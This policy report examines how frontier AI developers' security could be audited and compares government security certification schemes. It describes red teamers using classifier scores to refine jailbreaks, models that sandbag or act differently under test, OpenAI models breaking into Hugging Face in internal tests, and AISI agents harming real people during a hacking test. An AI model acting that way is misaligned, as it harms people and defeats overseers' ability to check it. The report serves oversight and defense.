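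Both laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't override a state law by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In the summer of 2026, Pozza and colleagues still expected New York's law to take effect on schedule. If a challenge succeeded, American developers would no longer be under the main legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework, because the federal review is voluntary and its framework is secret.

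### Which schemes amount to certification?

China's filing requirement is the closest to certification, because a provider must satisfy a regulator against stated criteria before it launches. It works like a licence, but it covers content more than security against attackers. In the EU and the two states, developers assess and declare their own security, and officials can investigate or punish them afterwards. The UK's institute evaluates models but does not certify them.

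| | Security criterion | Who wrote it | Who checks | What follows from failure | Type of scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | "Adequate" protection of model and infrastructure; details in a voluntary code | EU lawmakers; independent experts for the code | Developer first; AI Office can investigate and test | Fines up to 3% of turnover; restriction or recall | Supervised self-declaration |
| UK | Voluntary code for AI in general; no pass mark for frontier models | Government | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | No penalty under the code | Evaluation |
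| China | Scores for content and refusals; some technical controls | Standards agencies, with companies and state institutes | Provider's assessment, then the regulator's filing process | No lawful public launch without filing; possible suspension | Closest to certification; also works as a licence |
| California | Developer's own published framework | Legislature sets the topics; developer sets the level | Developer; Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | Supervised self-declaration |
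| New York (from January 2027) | Developer's own published framework, plus any state rules | Legislature, developer and financial regulator | Developer; financial regulator enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | Supervised self-declaration |

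## Who could verify compliance, and what access would they need?

The six companies that signed the September safety pact have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Companies face no penalty for missing the December date, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Each company is also due to form an internal team by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. The value of the audits will depend on how much access the auditors get and how independent they are of the companies.

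### What deeper access changes

Outsiders have mostly tested frontier models as customers use them, by sending requests and reading the answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests with far more access, in which CAISI (now CAISSI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release.

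Anthropic gave the testers versions of the model ranging from no safeguards to all of them, along with descriptions of how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on forbidden requests. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine attacks that were still being blocked. If a change of wording lowered the score from, say, 0.95 to 0.80, a tester could keep the change and try another. The version without safeguards shows what the model could do if an attack got past all of them, so testers can tell whether a jailbreak yields the model's full ability or a weaker answer.

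The institutes found several universal jailbreaks, one of them with an automated system that improved a weaker attack step by step. Another exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. This is Anthropic's own account, and it doesn't compare these testers with others who had less access, so it doesn't show how many of the flaws an ordinary customer would have found. But the scores would plausibly speed up a search, and a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

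Giving testers inside information, such as classifier scores, partly makes up for their shorter time. Attackers as a group have much longer than any tester, and they share what they learn. But real attackers don't see classifier scores, so these tests do exaggerate what five outsiders could do in a month. A good report would therefore give both results, one from testers with ordinary accounts and one from testers with inside information.

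Close cooperation could leave an institute partly judging its own advice. The institutes also advised Anthropic on what evidence it needed and how to monitor a released model, so this conflict would arise if the same people later had to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. An institute could avoid it by using separate teams for advice and for findings.

Even complete access to a finished model comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version couldn't have caught this. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also argues for looking earlier and more widely because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and because many risks depend as much on the company's procedures,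 such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, as on the model.

Apollo therefore wants "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as an employee. It has been preparing to become one, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that company leaders accepted the principle in September 2026, but warns that the promise may achieve little if the evaluators lack resources or nobody acts on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue unintended goals. It also recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. METR's October 2026 review at OpenAI found gaps in the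 company's monitoring of its own agents, which suggests that this kind of access can reveal problems a customer would never see.

### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far people can rely on an audit. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

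| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence the auditor needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Requests to several versions of the model, with classifiers on and off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Abilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
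| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties |
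| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; several independent audit teams; inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the best anyone was doing, and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, again with heavy investment.

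At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so a company hiding an unprotected model could get the same favourable report as an honest one. The auditor can still find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between the company's policy and its documents. But the conclusion covers only one system for a short time. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about the whole from a part, such as calling a company secure because one of its models resisted attack.

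AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's internal tests, which can reveal that it reported only the favourable ones. They also check that the model they are given is the one customers use. Their findings also depend on how many systems they sample and who chooses them. Suppose a company runs 200 internal AI systems and five of them have no monitoring. An auditor who examines 20 at random has about a 59% chance of missing all five, and would have to examine 90 to bring that chance below 5%. If the company chooses the 20, it can leave out all five.

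At AAL-3 and above, the auditor tries to catch deliberate deception. One method is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips have done with the training runs it has disclosed. A large unexplained difference could mean that the company has trained a model in secret. An AAL-3 audit would not satisfy someone who believed the company would exploit any opportunity to deceive. AAL-4 draws on arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need AAL-4.

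More access also helps with models that behave differently when tested, though it doesn't solve the problem. An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues include this check among the AAL-2 methods. An embedded evaluator could read records of the model's ordinary work, where nothing marks the task as a test. If the model cuts corners there but never in the evaluations, the evaluations are misleading. Good behavior in both is reassuring but not proof, since the model might be waiting for a rarer opportunity to misbehave.

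Companies have good reasons to resist giving this much access, since an auditor might leak secrets or lose a copy of the weights. The usual answer is to bring the auditor to the data, so AI auditors could work at the company's offices, on machines that record what they open. Companies preparing a merger already manage a similar risk with "clean teams", whose members may see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. Dividing the secrets among several auditors would limit the damage from any one leak, but someone would still need to see enough to notice flaws in how the parts fit together.

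The company also shouldn't be able to watch the auditor, because it could then learn the test questions. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and AISI to test a setup that protects both sides' secrets inside secure hardware. So far the trials have covered only small systems that no customer uses.

Testers can cause harm themselves. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute's AI agents took sustained action against real people during a hacking test, in which they had internet access to imitate an attacker's tools. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. If one of the most experienced government testers can have this kind of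 accident, an accreditor should probably inspect every verifier's own security before letting it handle a dangerous model.

### An audit from scope to expiry

Suppose a developer claims that its new model's safeguards would hold for four weeks against five specialists with ordinary accounts, and that it followed its own release procedure. An auditor working at about AAL-2 would begin by agreeing the scope with the developer in writing. The scope should name the model version, the classifier settings and every way customers can access the model, including through cloud resellers. Before either side knows the findings, they should also agree on who will see the report.

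The company then gives the auditor protected and unprotected versions of the model, the safety case, the internal test results, the incident log and the record of the release decision. If the company withholds the incident log without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, rather than leave incidents out of the report. To check that the company hasn't supplied a version made more cautious for the audit, the auditor can buy an ordinary account and statistically compare its answers with those of the supplied model.

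Staff interviews test whether people did what the documents describe. For example, the release checklist might show that the security team approved the launch on a Monday, while an engineer on that team remembers receiving the final version on Tuesday. Either the engineer is wrong or the team approved a model it hadn't seen. The auditor can settle the question from the file transfer logs, but would have had no reason to check them without the interview.

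Testing starts by rerunning a sample of the company's own evaluations to see whether the reported scores can be reproduced. Five specialists with ordinary accounts then attack the public service for four weeks, which tests the claim as the company stated it. A second team, with access to the classifier scores and design documents, looks for weaknesses the first team might miss.

If the first team fails but the second finds a universal jailbreak, the jailbreak makes a claim about ordinary accounts less believable, because an outsider could find the same technique by luck, though it doesn't strictly refute the claim. If the second team also discovers that one reseller's service runs without a classifier, that is a clearer failure, because customers there never had the promised protection. The company gets a chance to correct factual errors, for example by showing that the reseller had already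 closed that service, but it shouldn't be able to soften the conclusion.

The company should then make the repairs itself, because an auditor who designs a fix has an interest in finding that it works. In the retest, the auditor tries the original jailbreak and variations on it, since a narrow patch might stop only the exact wording in the report. The auditor also repeats some earlier tests, in case the repair has weakened something else or made the model refuse harmless requests.

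The final report should state when its findings expire. If the company adjusts its classifiers twice a week and any change voids the findings, they will last about three days. If no change voids them, the company could remove a classifier and keep the favourable report. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happened, and automatically monitor how the public service behaves. In this example, a fixed set of secret attacks could run after every adjustment, and the findings would lapse if more than an agreed number succeeded. There is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

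### Five possible verifiers

| | Expertise | Independence | Access | Capacity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Knows how states attack | Takes no fees, but uses such models itself | Cleared staff; classified intelligence | Large, with many other duties | Mostly secret |
| Civilian testing institute | Experience with several developers' models | Takes no fees; exposed to political pressure | Needs the developer's consent unless a law compels it | CAISSI is very small; AISI is larger | Can publish its results |
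| Federally funded research centre | Cybersecurity and AI for defence | Takes no developer money; depends on its government sponsor | Secure sites and existing contracts | Technical staff already in place | To its sponsor |
| Accredited private auditor | Specialists in evaluating frontier AI | Depends on who pays and who chooses | Whatever the contract or law provides | Few qualified people | Could lose its accreditation |
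| Industry-funded body | Could pay to attract leading specialists | No single company controls it, but the industry might | Voluntary at first, then a condition of sale | Potentially large | To a public overseer |

An intelligence agency such as the NSA is the best judge of whether a company's defences would stop another intelligence service, because it may have seen first-hand the state methods that private testers can only read about. This is a good reason to use the NSA's attack teams, but a weaker reason to make it the only verifier. Checking whether a company followed its release procedure doesn't require secret information, and the NSA has its own interest in powerful hacking models, which is a reason to involve someone else.

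Federation of American Scientists analyst Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess frontier models. These are private or university-run organisations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Under her plan, the Defense Department would choose qualified centres, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision.

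The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. They also have secure buildings and technical staff, which Liu cites in reply to the complaint that another assessor would add delay and expense. She counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the review as another advantage, but those relationships weaken their independence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that relies on the department for its contracts might hesitate to report that the NSA director had set the threshold badly. The centre's assessment would still be better than no second opinion, especially if the centre had to put it in writing before learning the agency's view.

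A civilian institute can look at more than hacking and publish what it finds. CAISI would need much more money and, given the White House's growing role in its work, some protection from political pressure. Several politicians want a stronger federal tester. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, included a federal testing role in an AI safety framework (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

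*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the most detailed case for resident government examiners. It names no author or issuing organisation, so readers can't judge whose interests it might serve. Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would first have six months to publish a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards matched the hazard level.

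The scale would give examiners a standard to check against, which most inspectors of frontier AI now lack. The proposal bases it on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Neither is a perfect match, because an AI model, unlike a kilogram of plutonium, can become more dangerous when someone connects it to better tools. Examiners would have to reclassify models often, and six months may be too short to agree on how to do so.

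The Pentagon already stations staff in weapons makers' plants, and federal examiners work inside large banks. Being there every day lets an examiner ask about a decision before the company carries it out. But an examiner who works alongside the same engineers for years may start to share their view of what is reasonable, or hope to get a job at the company. Rotating examiners regularly and requiring a waiting period before they can work for the company would reduce that risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* includes neither measure and doesn't name the agency that would employ the examiners.

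Private auditors could grow faster than a government office, and a company unhappy with one method might learn from another. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. Private laboratories in older certification schemes have faced the same problem. Brundage and colleagues note that forbidding payment by result isn't enough, because the auditor can still worry about future work. Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. An auditor who served only the six companies in the September pact, for equal fees, would exceed those limits, because each company would provide about 17% of its income.

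Finding auditors without ties to the companies is just as hard, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. A long ban on former employees would exclude some of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, require everyone else to disclose theirs, and let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. That seems a sensible compromise as long as the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it.

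The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain business from such a system. The same is true of FAR.AI, which joined the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations in signing a September letter to Senate leaders that asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The signatories' argument doesn't depend on that interest, because the company decides what a voluntary audit covers.

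Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants the industry to fund a standards body under federal oversight. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new body's board include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test those models for hacking, biological threats and signs of deception.

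At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight models, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the American market. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and could use outside auditors.

Rival executives including Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed Hassabis' idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Their support would make the voluntary stage easier to start, though companies may also prefer a regulator they help fund. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens. That agency would be less open to pressure from the industry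 but more open to it from the White House.

A review that begins 30 days before release would also miss much of what embedded evaluators are supposed to catch, because a company could use a model internally for months before submitting it. Hassabis includes tests for attempts to bypass safeguards, but the body would also need the right to inspect models while they are used only internally.

Its funding could nevertheless solve the biggest problem with private auditors. Each developer would pay a compulsory fee to the body, which would choose and pay the auditor, so no company could punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. The companies could still jointly lobby for easier tests. Under Hassabis's plan, they would help develop the first tests, and the body would "eventually" write its own in secret, but he gives no date for the change.

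## How well has government certification worked in computer security?

Most proposals for verifying AI companies borrow from schemes that governments already use for ordinary computer security. Four of these schemes are especially relevant, and they differ a little in who does the testing, who pays for it and who decides whether to certify.

| Scheme | What it certifies | Who tests | Who pays for the test | Who issues the result |
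|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A vendor's security claims about a product | Licensed commercial laboratory | Vendor | National certification body |
| FIPS 140 | A component that encrypts data and handles keys | Accredited commercial laboratory | Vendor | Joint US and Canadian programme |
| CMMC | A defence contractor's protection of sensitive information | Contractor, accredited firm or Pentagon staff, depending on the level | Contractor, except for tests by Pentagon staff | Whoever did the assessment |
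| FedRAMP | A cloud service | Independent assessor | Cloud provider | FedRAMP, after which each agency makes its own decision |

### Common Criteria and the laboratories that vendors hire

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. According to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), governments created it in the 1990s by merging the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for security products, with Canadian and European standards. Under the Orange Book, the NSA evaluated products itself, and certified products lagged well behind what ordinary customers could buy. Common Criteria moved most of the testing to commercial laboratories.

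The vendor first writes a security target, a document that defines which part of the product the evaluation covers and what the vendor claims about it. A laboratory checks those claims, and a government body grants the certificate based on the laboratory's report. The certificate has an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 (basic functional testing) to EAL7 (formal mathematical verification of the design). As with FedRAMP's classes, a higher level means a more thorough evaluation, not necessarily a more secure product.

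The vendor's control over the scope of the evaluation is a serious weakness. In Securosis' *Is Common Criteria Certification Worth Anything?*, a security analyst points out that a product can reach high assurance with weak requirements and a narrow scope. For example, a firewall maker could leave the remote administration page out of the security target and earn a good certificate for the rest, even if anyone could break in through that page. The analyst advises private buyers to ignore the certificate and ask how the vendor develops and tests its code.

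Certification is also slow and expensive. *Uncommon Criteria* (2011), by DLT, a company that sells technology to government, estimated that it took one to two years and that laboratory fees could easily exceed $250,000. These figures are old and come from a single reseller, but at that pace a vendor might well release a new version before the old one was certified. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations* notes that later versions may need testing again.

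Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, was the best-known critic of the scheme's incentives. He argued that a vendor who chooses and pays the laboratory will want one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Governments can withdraw a laboratory's licence, which should discourage laboratories from competing by lowering their standards, but Anderson and his colleagues doubted that agencies had ever done so for poor work. Defenders of the British scheme replied that the certification body takes a direct part in every evaluation and that the national accreditation service regularly audits the laboratories.

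Anderson's argument explains why laboratories might be lenient, but not how lenient they are. Measuring that would require giving several laboratories the same flawed product and comparing their reports. The British defence is plausible where officials have the time and skill to question a report, but much weaker if they mostly check that the paperwork is complete.

The scheme's one clear success is that governments accept certificates based on tests in one another's countries, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in every market. According to UT Austin's course notes, 26 governments accepted one another's evaluations up to EAL4.

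### FIPS 140 and the cost of waiting

FIPS 140 is a narrower standard that covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and manage keys. US agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. Much of the testing is unusually clear-cut. An encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key and input, so a testing laboratory can compare the module's output with the known correct one. NIST and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report.

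That review became a bottleneck. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing company Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in the government's process in September 2025, with an estimated 15 people to handle them. The programme had issued seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken longer than the five years a validation lasts. But two slow months aren't a fair measure of the long-run pace, and officials planned quicker reviews for simpler modules to clear the queue by mid-2026.

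The programme seems to have made some progress on its backlog. In May, Archer (2026) wrote for the vendor SafeLogic, in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, that the programme had spent the past year working to reduce it. But in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* (2026), ABI Research still put the wait before review at close to two years. It estimated that the whole certification takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost $200,000 or more. In late November, NIST was still telling laboratories in its *Modules In Process List* that a report would get a reviewer "as resources become available".

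Delays in certification can make a certified product less secure than an uncertified one. A validation applies to the version the laboratory tested. If a researcher finds a flaw in that version, the vendor may be able to fix it within days, but the fixed module is a new version and may need another validation. In the meantime, an agency has to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. A rule that only requires a certificate encourages the agency to use the flawed module.

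Similarly, a change to the standard can take a module off the active list even if no one has found a flaw in it. According to Lawlor, by autumn 2025 vendors could no longer submit revalidations under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard. Modules validated under that version were due to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. NIST said agencies could keep using them in existing systems but not buy them for new ones.

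### CMMC and the return to self-assessment

The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, many of which hold information that isn't classified but would still help a foreign state. Companies that hold the more sensitive kind of this information must meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet them, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

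The Pentagon responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, and simplified it in 2024. At Level 1, companies assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and companies at this level with defence-related information would need an accredited private firm to assess them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and Pentagon staff do the assessment. Contractors already had to meet the Level 2 requirements, so the main change at that level was the outside assessment.

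The Pentagon's CMMC program had far too few assessors. CyberSheath, a company that helps contractors prepare, cited an estimate that 118,000 companies would need Level 2 certification. At the time, 83 firms were accredited to assess them and 431 companies had certificates, less than 0.4% of the total. Each firm would have had to complete about 118 assessments a month to finish before outside assessment became a general contract condition on 10 November 2026. By May there were still only around 100 firms. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts said the Pentagon needed thousands.

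GAO found in March that the Pentagon hadn't worked out what to do if private assessors couldn't meet demand. It warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying compliance. Unlike companies that sell preparation services, GAO doesn't benefit when contractors worry about a queue for assessments.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside-assessment phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. In 2021 the department had estimated that an assessment would cost $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the government still inspects selected companies.

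The Pentagon has therefore gone back to relying mainly on contractors' self-assessments, which its inspector general had found inadequate. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessment scores were at a record high in August, but that the contractors themselves doubted the scores were accurate. Some of the rise could reflect real improvement, but nobody can tell how much without checking the scores.

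In September, Davies said that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to a public consultation supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Many respondents were contractors that would have had to pay for the assessments, so this is weak evidence about whether the assessments improve security. Davies' better argument was that compliance is a "point-in-time check", while attackers adapt constantly. She also objected that CMMC protects data but does nothing for the machines on a manufacturer's production line.

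Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, disagreed in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, arguing that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. Some contractors seem to agree, or at least expect the requirement to return. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports an October survey by the assessment company Redspin, in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Late that month, the Pentagon's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for fixing the programme.

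### FedRAMP's faster reviews

FedRAMP began in 2011 so that federal agencies wouldn't each have to assess the same cloud services from scratch. A cloud provider pays an independent assessor, and FedRAMP reviews the evidence before each agency makes its own authorisation decision.

FedRAMP authorisation was slow for most of the programme's history. In 2024 it took more than a year on average. By August 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, estimated that it took about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations in the fiscal year ending in September 2025 and cleared its backlog.

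Part of the change is a new path called FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence than on long written descriptions. Suppose a provider requires every administrator to log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Under the old approach, the provider would describe the rule in a document and an assessor would check a sample of accounts. Under the new one, software could check every account daily and report any administrator without a second factor. Knox Systems, a company that helps providers through the process, counts 56 such security indicators for low-impact services and 61 for moderate-impact ones. It says everyone must adopt the new rules from 1 January 2027.

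FedRAMP started with small pilots. It received 26 submissions in the first round and initially authorised 12. The second round ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). Testing the rules on a few volunteers before making them compulsory seems wiser than setting a deadline before there are enough assessors to meet it, as the Pentagon did with CMMC.

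However, the speed figures don't show whether hackers break into the newly authorised services less often. A five-week review might be better than a year-long one if most of the year was spent waiting, but reviewers could also miss more. The costs are uncertain too. In January 2026, 15 years after the programme began, FedRAMP (2026) was still proposing to make providers report what they pay for independent assessments.

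### How a suspect algorithm entered a NIST standard

The certification schemes so far check products and companies against a standard, so they offer little protection if the standard itself is bad. NIST discovered this with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator it standardised in 2006. Programs use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can often work out the keys.

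Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, both printed in the standard. At each step the generator used a secret number *s* twice. It multiplied P by *s* to get its next secret number, and multiplied Q by *s* to get its output. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. An eavesdropper with *d* could take the output point *s*Q and multiply it by *d*:

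*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The result, *s*P, gives the generator's next secret number, which an attacker can use to calculate all later output. The generator discarded 16 bits of each output, but the attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities. Cryptographers considered it infeasible to calculate *d* from P and Q alone, so the weakness would help only the person who had chosen the points that way.

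The NSA provided Dual EC DRBG, as NIST's John Kelsey acknowledged in a 2014 talk. He said that, looking back, there were "many reasons we should have rejected or modified" it (Kelsey (2014), in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*). Outside experts had raised doubts by 2007, but NIST didn't advise against using it until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a back door. NIST dropped the algorithm from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Although nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew *d*, users of a security standard shouldn't have to trust whoever chose its constants.

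When the reports appeared, about 70 government vendors were still using the algorithm, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). Conformity testing couldn't have protected their customers from the suspected back door, because a module that implemented the standard perfectly would have included it.

A panel of outside experts later found "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" behind the decision, according to NIST. Among other problems, NIST lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*.

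This is fairly strong evidence against relying on consultation between agencies to catch an intelligence agency's mistakes or hidden interests. NIST was a separate body with its own legal responsibility for the standard, and it still deferred to the NSA. Under Executive Order 14409, the officials whom the NSA director consults have less power than NIST had, because they can't reject the threshold. Outside cryptographers found the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year because the standard was public, and they couldn't do the same with a classified benchmark.

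The comparison is imperfect, because a badly set AI threshold would let some models skip review or delay others, but it wouldn't put a back door in them. The NSA's influence also isn't always harmful. In the 1970s it helped strengthen DES, an American encryption standard, against attacks that outsiders didn't yet know about, although it also pressed for a shorter key. The NSA's knowledge makes its advice worth seeking, as long as someone competent has the power to reject it.

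### HAWK and the December warnings

A standard written in good faith and reviewed carefully can still fail when attackers improve. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A team that included researchers at Leiden University designed it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

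In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack on HAWK. The work took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack exploits a previously unused symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and effectively halves the scheme's key strength in bits. A key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take only about 2^64, or 18 billion billion times fewer. Against HAWK-256, the smallest version, the released code should recover a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

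HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They could act quickly because nobody had deployed the scheme and the attack was easy to confirm. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. He says that another of Anthropic's results, a faster attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher, takes much more expert effort to check.

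NIST had not approved HAWK, so the attack didn't invalidate a certification. In one sense the process worked, because the flaw came to light before anyone relied on the scheme. But two years of human review hadn't found it, and if the attack had come a few years later, it might have affected a finished standard.

On December 2, three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems already in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

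Official warnings about the discoveries differed somewhat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the three-agency notice found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if, say, an attack were practical only for a state pursuing a valuable target, but outsiders can't judge that without the names of the algorithms.

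A certificate for a module that uses an affected algorithm could remain formally correct, since the module still implements the algorithm properly. But the module's buyer has always had less protection than the certificate implied, because the weaknesses aren't new. The buyer also can't find out whether a particular module is affected. There are good reasons to keep the details from attackers, but officials will eventually have to give certificate holders more useful information.

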